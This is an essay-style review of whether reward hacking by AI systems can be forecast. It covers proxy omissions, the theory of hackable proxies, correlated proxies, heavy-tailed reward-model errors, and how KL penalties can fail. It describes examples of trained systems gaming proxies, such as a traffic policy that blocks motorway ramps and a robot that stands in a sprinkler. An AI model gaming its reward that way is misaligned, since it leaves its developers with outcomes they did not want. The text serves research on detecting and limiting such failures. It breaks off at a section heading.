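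Several commenters on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* thought this missed the point. One asks whether Pope is just proposing to use the true reward function. Another accepts the steps but points out that nothing in the ancestral environment distinguished a liking for good food from a liking for anything with the same taste. A designer who wants the liking for good food can communicate this only through examples, and may not realise which alternatives the examples need to rule out. A third adds that refusing to reward bad actions in training doesn't help if the system first encounters them after training.

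Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but think this makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they explain that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, so making people really friendly was a simple way to make them look friendly. A model trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so its training relies less on such shortcuts, and it could learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly.

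That argument is plausible but rather speculative, since biologists still disagree about why friendship evolved. It also concerns the motives of the trained system, whereas Pope's steps concern the reward. Pope's account is encouraging for anyone trying to forecast how a learner will exploit its reward, because it implies that examining the reward circuits shows what the learner will come to like. It helps much less with a system that has stopped learning and then meets something new, which is the case that worries his critics.

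### What the taste receptors reveal

Sucralose shows most clearly why knowing the evaluator matters. An observer who knew only the selection target would see no reason for anyone to want a food that supplies no energy. Someone who knew that the sweet taste receptor responds to molecules that bind to it, regardless of the energy they supply, could predict that a molecule the body can't use as fuel would still taste sweet if it bound well.

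That forecast covers whether an exploit exists, its direction and part of its form, but not which molecule it will be or when someone will find it. A chemist discovered saccharin by accident in 1879, when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands. The severity of the exploit is just as uncertain, because a sweetener without energy is useless in a famine but may benefit someone who eats too much.

An experiment on other animals comes close to a real test. Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals*, examined a gene needed for the sweet receptor in twelve species and found it broken in seven. They then offered sweet substances to two of the twelve. Asian otters, which have a broken gene, showed no preference for them. Spectacled bears, which have a working one, preferred sugars and also liked some calorie-free sweeteners. The target is the same for both species, so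 no one could have predicted this difference from the target alone.

The appeal of ice cream is harder to foresee because ice cream combines several things that people like. DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018), in *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, asked people in a brain scanner to bid for snacks whose energy came mainly from fat, mainly from carbohydrate or from both. People bid more for the snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate, even though all three kinds had the same calories and people found them equally familiar and liked them equally. Brain areas involved in reward also responded more strongly to the combination. Measuring the response to each nutrient separately would not have revealed this extra value.

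The effect may not hold for everyone. A later study from the same line of research (Perszyk et al., 2021) found it in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity. Rogers and colleagues (2024) asked 224 people to each rate one of three sets of foods online. People gave higher ratings to foods with similar amounts of energy from carbohydrate and fat but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, not to foods with more energy per gram.

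These results bear on the aliens' mistake. Sugar supplies about 4 kilocalories per gram and fat about 9. Ice cream with 20 grams of sugar and 10 grams of fat per 100 grams therefore gets 80 kilocalories from sugar and 90 from fat, a nearly even split. The same weight of a mixture of equal parts honey and fat gets about 164 kilocalories from sugar and 450 from fat. Someone who knew that people like an even split would have predicted something closer to ice cream than to that mixture. But roughly three parts honey to one part fat would also give an even split, so the rule narrows down the possible foods without singling out ice cream. The rule is also an explanation after the fact, since Rogers and colleagues already knew about ice cream when they chose their foods.

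Each further piece of knowledge improves the forecast:

| What the observer knows | Forecast for sweeteners | Forecast for rich foods |
|---|---|---|
| Only the selection target | None | People will seek nourishing food |
| Also the taste receptors | Something sweet that supplies no energy | Something sweet, fatty and salty |
| Also the response to amounts and mixtures | Roughly how sweet people will want it | Moderately sweet, with energy from both sugar and fat |
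| Also what people can make cheaply | A substance that factories can produce in bulk | Cream and plant sugar, rather than bear fat and honey |

### Liking food and overeating

Taste may be the wrong evaluator to study for predicting overeating. People may overeat because of how the body controls appetite, rather than because they prefer sweeter or fatter food.

*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall et al., 2019) reports the best-known experiment on this. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed food (industrially made food such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on each diet were matched for energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they liked.

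Participants ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet, and they gained 0.9 kilograms on the former and lost 0.9 kilograms on the latter. A forecaster who looked only at the nutrients on offer would have predicted no difference.

People did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, so a simple preference for tastier food is an unlikely explanation. But they ate those meals faster, and the ultra-processed food, excluding drinks, contained nearly twice as much energy per gram. One likely explanation is that signals of fullness depend partly on the weight of food eaten and take time to arrive, so people can swallow a lot of energy before they feel full. Another is that people keep eating until they have had enough protein. Protein intake was almost the same on both diets, and all the extra energy came from fat and carbohydrate.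 The experiment cannot separate these causes because the diets differed in several ways.

Critics also objected that two weeks is too short to reveal long-term effects. Two later trials found differences in the same direction but of very different sizes. Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight men in Japan each diet for a week, and the men ate about 810 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed one. Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults in England each diet for eight weeks, with both designed to follow national healthy-eating guidelines. Participants lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

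A forecaster who had read Hall and colleagues would have correctly predicted a worse result from the ultra-processed diet in England, but would also have expected people to gain weight on it, which they did not. How badly the diet did depended on what else was in it and probably on what people had been eating before.

Knowing how appetite works would also change what kind of exploit people expect. Someone who studied only taste receptors would look for unusually delicious food, while someone who studied fullness would look for food that is soft, dense in energy and quick to eat, and might find it in products that nobody considers a treat.

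### Where the two sides disagree

There is little disagreement that human appetites for food could have been predicted. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist says that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about "sex and sugar and fun" and not about gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could. He adds that they could also predict what today's language models would care about, and names three things so foreign that the dialogue prints them as untranslatable. He thinks a good enough observer could make the forecast, but doubts that humans are good enough observers of AI.

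Much of the remaining disagreement is about how specific a forecast must be, and both sides could be right for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares need a forecast of the form, because if only a narrow range of outcomes would be good for humans, knowing roughly what kind of thing a powerful system will want is little comfort. Pope needs only the direction, because a developer who sees that a reward favours something bad can change the reward before training goes further.

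There is still a factual disagreement about how much developers can know. They can usually see the reward function, as Ev could see human drives, and they can test a learned reward model even if they can't read it. The trained system's own drives are harder to examine. Davis's optimist argues that developers can give far more detailed feedback than evolution did, which leaves less room for strange drives. The pessimist replies that feedback selects for whatever looks good to the people giving it. We can't tell from how ice cream became popular which of them is right about AI.

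*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that the book offers analogies instead of evidence, and no theory that data could refute. Researchers could test the claim about unpredictability, at least for rewards, by showing forecasters the reward function and training environment of a system whose behaviour they have never seen, asking them to write down what it will do to score well, and comparing their answers with what it does. The ice cream example can't be used for this test because every forecaster already knows that people like ice cream.

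## What the proxy leaves out

A tutor teaches a pupil for ten hours a week and divides the time between arithmetic and writing. The parents care about both subjects but pay a bonus that depends only on the arithmetic mark. Writing is then an omitted attribute, meaning something that counts for the target but not for the proxy. Someone who knew nothing else about the tutor or the test could predict that the tutor would spend fewer hours on writing.

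This forecast depends on the ten-hour limit. If the proxy and an omitted attribute draw on the same limited resource, the optimiser can raise the score by diverting it from the omitted attribute, and will tend to do so until that attribute reaches its minimum.

### A fixed budget

Let x be the hours spent on arithmetic and y the hours spent on writing, so that x + y = 10. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that the first hour on a subject teaches the pupil more than the ninth. A simple target with this property is √x + √y. If the tutor starts with two hours of arithmetic and gradually adds more, the target changes as follows:

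| Hours of arithmetic | Hours of writing | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The bonus helps at first, because the pupil had been getting too little arithmetic. The target peaks at an even split, then falls to about 25 per cent below where it began. Parents who checked early would conclude that the bonus was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lower bound, and the target rises with each attribute. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as possible. Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute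 the proxy omits settles at its lower bound.

If an omitted attribute settled above its lower bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how severe the loss can be. It applies if going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad, a condition that diminishing returns can produce. The loss can then be arbitrarily large if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in the target per unit of resource spent on it. In the tutor's case, a subject's sensitivity after x hours is 1/(2√x), which is 0.35 for arithmetic at two hours and 0.18 for writing at eight. Moving time from writing to arithmetic therefore raises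 the target until the sensitivities are equal, at five hours each.

They also prove that a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes improves the target at first, if the optimiser wastes nothing. A developer who can estimate sensitivities can therefore predict whether optimisation will help at first and roughly how far it can go before it does harm, but not how soon it will reach that point.

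Neth objects that the condition in the second theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies only that the loss would be large if the lower bounds were low, and they may not be. The tutor, for example, can't spend less than zero hours on writing. It is too strong because it excludes every target with a limit on how bad things can get, yet Neth shows that a target confined between 0 and 1 can fail in much the same way. Neither objection affects the first theorem, the one that supports a forecast of direction.

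### Attributes that do not compete

The first theorem assumes that increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared, limited resource. This assumption fails if the omitted attribute draws on a different resource. If the pupil's aunt teaches writing at weekends, cutting the aunt's lessons gives the tutor no more time for arithmetic. The assumption also fails if the omitted attribute helps to produce the measured one. If the arithmetic test is full of long word problems, the tutor has a reason to keep teaching some reading, even if nobody pays for it.

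The assumption can also hold over only part of the range, as in an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As the system optimises the proxy, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5, but it ends at about 14.1, with revenue and engagement near 7.1 and the other two at zero. They stop at zero even if their lower bounds are far below it, because the square of a negative number is positive, so making well-being negative would use up the budget instead of freeing it. This limits the loss in this example. If a real system could gain clicks by making its users steadily more miserable, the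 constraint would have a different shape and the loss could be much larger. To forecast severity, one needs to know how far the omitted features can fall before lowering them further stops raising the proxy.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A stricter approach is to ask whether improving the proxy could ever make the target worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a target as hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

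"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It may give two plans the same score when the owner prefers one, but it never gives the worse plan a higher score. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

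Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. This rule isn't quite reliable. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.9, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. The proxy scores the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), but the attic and kitchen are worth 1.9 to the owner. The omitted value also has to be small compared with the differences between plans.

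So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. If it can also clean each room with some probability, the safe proxy is no longer safe. In the earlier example with three rooms of equal value, if the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is 1 and the target is 1.5. If the probability for the attic then rises by 0.1 and the probability for the kitchen falls by 0.2, the proxy rises to 1.1 and the target falls to 1.4.

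The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy and a target are always hackable if both are non-trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same score. The only exception is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the target does. The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

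where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) measures how often the policy π does so, usually giving less weight to later steps. The proxy and the target are two weighted sums of the same frequencies. Unless they rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. When policies can vary continuously, there is always room to make that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, since these can also vary slightly in every direction.

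A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so the target's weights can change slightly without reversing any comparison. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has a non-trivial unhackable proxy whose ranking isn't exactly the same as the target's. They find one by gradually changing the target's weights until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line, because any non-trivial reward would then produce either the target's ranking or its reverse. It also extends the main theorem to errors in a simulated environment, which can misrank policies even if the reward is correct. For these errors, a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe approximation exists.

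Hackability does little to help rank proxies by risk, because nearly every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising nine hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the other four would avoid it. Skalse and colleagues accept that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest weighting disagreements between the proxy and the true reward by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them.

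The definition of a hackable proxy leaves out limits on the robot's resources. Cleaning the kitchen less often doesn't raise the proxy reward by itself, so a robot with plenty of time and power has no reason to neglect the kitchen. A robot whose battery lasts for only two rooms will skip the kitchen to save power for the other rooms. The proxy is equally hackable in both cases, but the harm is predictable only when the rooms compete for limited battery power.

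### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as typical human driving, and picks a measure that correlates with the target in that setting. They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, and a proxy can be imperfect without counting as hackable.

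A developer can measure the correlation in advance by recording the reference policy's behaviour, asking people to judge a sample of it, and comparing their judgements with the proxy. The judges only need to recognise good and bad cases, not write down the whole target.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the target was short journeys. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose. The last column is for policies trained with an added penalty for departing from the reference policy.

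| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | Smaller reward model replaces a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
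| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

All five proxies were correlated with the target under the reference policy, and training on each proxy alone led to reward hacking. The definition therefore fits these cases, but we can't tell from them whether a positive correlation distinguishes proxies that fail from those that hold, because none of the five held. The researchers also chose the penalty that gave the highest true reward in each environment, and a developer may be unable to measure true reward.

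A proxy can also correlate highly with what people value and still be disastrous to optimise. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a railway junction with four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The proxy gives the same values except that it scores the crash at 1. Suppose the reference policy causes a crash once in a thousand times and otherwise uses the other three settings equally often. The correlation is then about 0.99, but an optimiser will choose the crash every time.

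What protects against this is limiting how far the optimised policy departs from the reference policy. If gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far a policy departs from the reference policy. If the reference policy picks an action a share q of the time in a given situation, a policy that always picks that action there has a χ² of 1/q − 1. Always choosing the crash gives 999. The proxy gain is about 1.6, but the formula subtracts about 4.8 from it, which leaves no guarantee that the true reward will rise.

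The formula doesn't apply if the optimised policy does something that the reference policy never does. If the reference policy never crashed, the correlation would be 1, and the data would contain no sign of the problem. The lizards in the treeless desert presented the same difficulty, because no one could have learned from their past that perches were dangerous. The formula can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are cases where a policy could improve both proxy and target but the formula can't be used to confirm it.

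### Knowing what was left out

The main objection to forecasting from omitted attributes is that listing them requires already knowing the target. A designer who knew it that well could presumably have included every attribute in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell encounter the same problem when they consider a robot that leaves omitted attributes unchanged, since the robot would have to protect a large and unknown set of things.

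The objection is weaker than it looks, because people often omit things they know about but can't easily measure. Community well-being is one example, and writing is another, since the tutor's employers know they care about it. The first theorem also applies to each omitted attribute separately, so an incomplete list still supports correct forecasts for the attributes on it. But an incomplete list can't support a forecast of severity, which may depend mostly on the unlisted attributes.

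A forecaster could also start by listing the resources that the optimiser can spend, such as time, money or other people's patience, and then ask what else depends on them. Three of the cases studied by Laidlaw and colleagues give a rough test of this:

- With insulin, the method works well. The proxy rewards saving money, insulin costs money, and health depends on insulin. One would forecast smaller doses and worse health, and the policy did tend to give less insulin, which took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.
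- With traffic, it works in part. Drivers' waiting time is a resource that the optimiser can spend, so one might forecast that some drivers will wait longer. The policy blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so that traffic already on it moved faster. The list alone doesn't reveal that the drivers on the ramps would be the ones to wait.
- With the tomatoes, it fails. The robot raises its score by standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appears watered. The fault is in what the evaluator perceives, and a list of resources doesn't include it.

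This is weak evidence because the results were known before the forecasts were made, but it suggests that the method is better suited to trade-offs than to measurement faults.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to make such forecasts numerical. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that their employers can't measure. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output. For each quality, a distortion index compares the system's effective weight with the designer's:

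D = λ · (reward weight / designer's weight) + (1 − λ).

λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover have a reward weight of zero, so they all get the lowest index, 1 − λ. The model supports the forecast that the system will put too little effort into them. Wang and Huang also conclude that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, if all qualities respond to effort in the same way.

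That second conclusion is too strong. Suppose three qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. If the reward weights are 3, 1.2 and 0, and the designer's weights are all 1, the indices are 2, 1.1 and 0.5. The system then divides its effort 73, 22 and 5 per cent, but the designer would want a third for each. The second quality gets too little effort despite an index above 1, because so much goes to the first. Calculating the index also requires the designer's true weights, which Wang and Huang propose to estimate from experts or user studies, and the index can't distinguish among the unmeasured qualities.

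A proxy that includes every attribute can still be unsafe if it weighs them wrongly, a case Cross and colleagues examine. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its proxy rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies are highest when the system gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. If attributes a and b share a budget of 10, with a target of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b, spending everything on b maximizes the proxy. The target is then 10, but spending everything on a would make it 20.

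Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, the worst outcome such a proxy can lead to is the least valuable of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. A designer who can judge those states could therefore estimate the worst case without knowing how the proxy's weights are wrong. But the theorem shows only that some proxy leads to that outcome, and they point out that it doesn't indicate how likely training is to produce that proxy.

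### How much optimisation a flawed proxy can bear

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the target. It also argues that a system with limited capabilities can use a much simpler proxy and still do better than the status quo. A forecast of how severe the exploitation will be therefore has to specify how capable the optimiser is, as well as what the proxy omits.

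*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods with a single setting for how strongly they optimise the proxy. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as that setting increases or changes direction exactly once. The tutor's target rises and then falls. If a developer measures it occasionally and sees it begin to fall, optimising harder won't bring it back up. The theorem doesn't predict where the peak will be.

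*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes another approach: training a policy against every reward sufficiently correlated with the target, instead of a single reward. This reduces the need to know which attribute is missing, but it still relies on the correlation.

An error in the proxy can also do harm without giving a bad output the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines training that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, training may lead to reward hacking. If it scores lower than the best output but higher than the system's initial average, training can stall near it for a while. A developer who checked only which output scores highest would miss the second problem.

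## The size of the proxy's errors at the extremes

Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives the remaining one, a bad one, the highest score. A system that produces one answer per question will give a bad answer once in 1,000 questions. Under best-of-n sampling, the system produces n answers and returns the one with the highest score, so it will return a bad answer about 63 per cent of the time with 1,000 samples and more than 99 per cent of the time with 5,000.

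The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases. But an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model greatly overrates it, and an optimiser that searches for high scores will find both kinds. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large the errors are among the highest-scoring answers.

### Light and heavy tails

In the simplest model, the proxy is the target plus an independent error. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an average target value of 2. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the target. If the error has three times the variance of the target, the share is a quarter. High scores therefore overstate the target, but selecting harder never makes the target worse on average.

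This result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. To see the effect, suppose that good answers are worth 1, bad answers are worth 0, and half of all answers are good. The table gives the probability that an answer with a certain score is good, for three kinds of error:

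| Score | Normal error | Error with exponential tails | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential one is a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and the heavy-tailed one is Student's t with three degrees of freedom.)

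A score of 10 requires an error of 9 if the answer is good and 10 if it is bad. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly good. With exponential tails, the ratio is about 2.7 for every score above 1, so a higher score is no stronger evidence that the answer is good. With heavy tails, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and the ratio approaches 1 as scores rise. An extreme score then indicates little beyond an extreme error, and selecting for higher scores approaches choosing at random.

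Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these three outcomes hold generally when the errors are independent and the target has a fixed range. If the target has no upper limit, the outcome depends on whether the target or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when both tails follow power laws and the target's is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extremes, because a very high score probably comes from a very good candidate.

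### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its error. No imperfect proxy avoids this.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that fits only ordinary cases, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
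- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals manipulates the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the typical range.

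The heavy-tailed case is regressional because the error has the same distribution for every answer, yet the error can cancel the whole benefit of selection. Bayes' rule helps only if the designer knows the error distribution. In the normal example, discounting halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the best choice is an answer that scores about 2.3, which has a 76 per cent chance of being good, rather than the answer with the highest score.

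### How selective one can be

A high overall correlation between proxy and target doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether the two still correlate among the top-scoring candidates. For power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, one should select no fewer than about half of them. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If target and error are both normal, by contrast, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion.

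Among the top-scoring candidates, the correlation between proxy score and true quality can become negative. When errors follow a power law, an error that exceeds some threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so its score typically exceeds the cutoff by more and it ranks higher within the group.

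El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose proxy underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape what a user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the target, while the highest target score was 56,539. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed. This is only a toy example, but it shows that a plausible mistake about feedback can produce heavy-tailed errors without anyone adding them by hand.

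### Why a penalty on drift can fail

Training a language model against a reward model learned from people's comparisons is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does.

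Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy may do no better on the target than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

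For example, suppose that the starting model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces one of these outputs a share 10/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before, which raises its average reward by at least 10. The table shows how far it drifts, and compares it with a case in which the probability is e^(−t), an exponential tail:

| Score threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | χ², heavy tail |
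|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 10 million |

The heavy-tailed policy in the last row behaves exactly like the starting model 99.99 per cent of the time. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, so even a millionfold increase adds only about 14 times the output's new probability. As the threshold rises, the policy needs so few high-scoring outputs that the total KL divergence falls towards zero. With an exponential tail, high scores become rare fast enough to keep the total near 10.

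The last column gives the χ² measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used to limit the harm from a correlated proxy. It depends on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it rises as the outputs become more extreme. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergences, a related family of measures that includes ln(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting such a divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on a reward model, the proxy stayed closer to the true reward with a Rényi divergence than with a KL penalty.

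Catastrophic Goodhart is possible but not certain. Kwa and colleagues point out that the policies they construct are not the only ones with a high reward, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error. For example, if a trading system's measured profits and losses are capped, a ruinous loss receives the same penalty as a large loss that reaches the cap, so the system has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

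Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty can raise the target without limit if the target has no upper bound and the target and the error are independent and light-tailed. The reliability of a KL penalty therefore depends partly on how heavy the error's tails are, which developers can try to measure before training.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from two reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The researchers plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which infers how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample. Most of the results looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

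Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't guarantee, light-tailed errors.

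Estimating the shape of a tail takes a lot of data. The shape parameter, ξ, is 0 for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard formula for its standard error, which is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values beyond a high threshold. If the true shape is 0.2 and a developer uses the top 100 of 10,000 scores, the standard error is 0.12, so the developer could easily mistake the heavy tail for a light one. A lower threshold would provide more values, but it would also introduce bias by including values from the middle of the distribution, according to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the Hill estimator to decide how cautiously to select answers to each prompt.

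Score tails can also mislead because their shape depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer replaces every score with its logarithm, the tail becomes much lighter, but best-of-n sampling still returns the same answers because their order hasn't changed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) estimates the upper tail of the scores from a small sample to predict the highest score in a larger one. This method predicts the proxy score, and the target may change quite differently.

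Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing true quality with the rank of the score, which requires people or an automatic checker to judge a sample of answers. If quality falls among the highest ranks, selecting from more samples may eventually make the results worse. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, they found few such failures, all in code generation. They then used half the data to set a limit on the number of samples, and the test reliably predicted where that limit would help on the other half. This is close to the forecast a developer needs, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the benefit about as well.

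Such a test also can't cover selection from more answers than it contains. If the fault affects only the top 1 in 1,000 answers, as in the reward model at the start of this section, it has little effect until n approaches 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee that selection will remain safe when n exceeds the size of the set.

### The scaling laws of 2022

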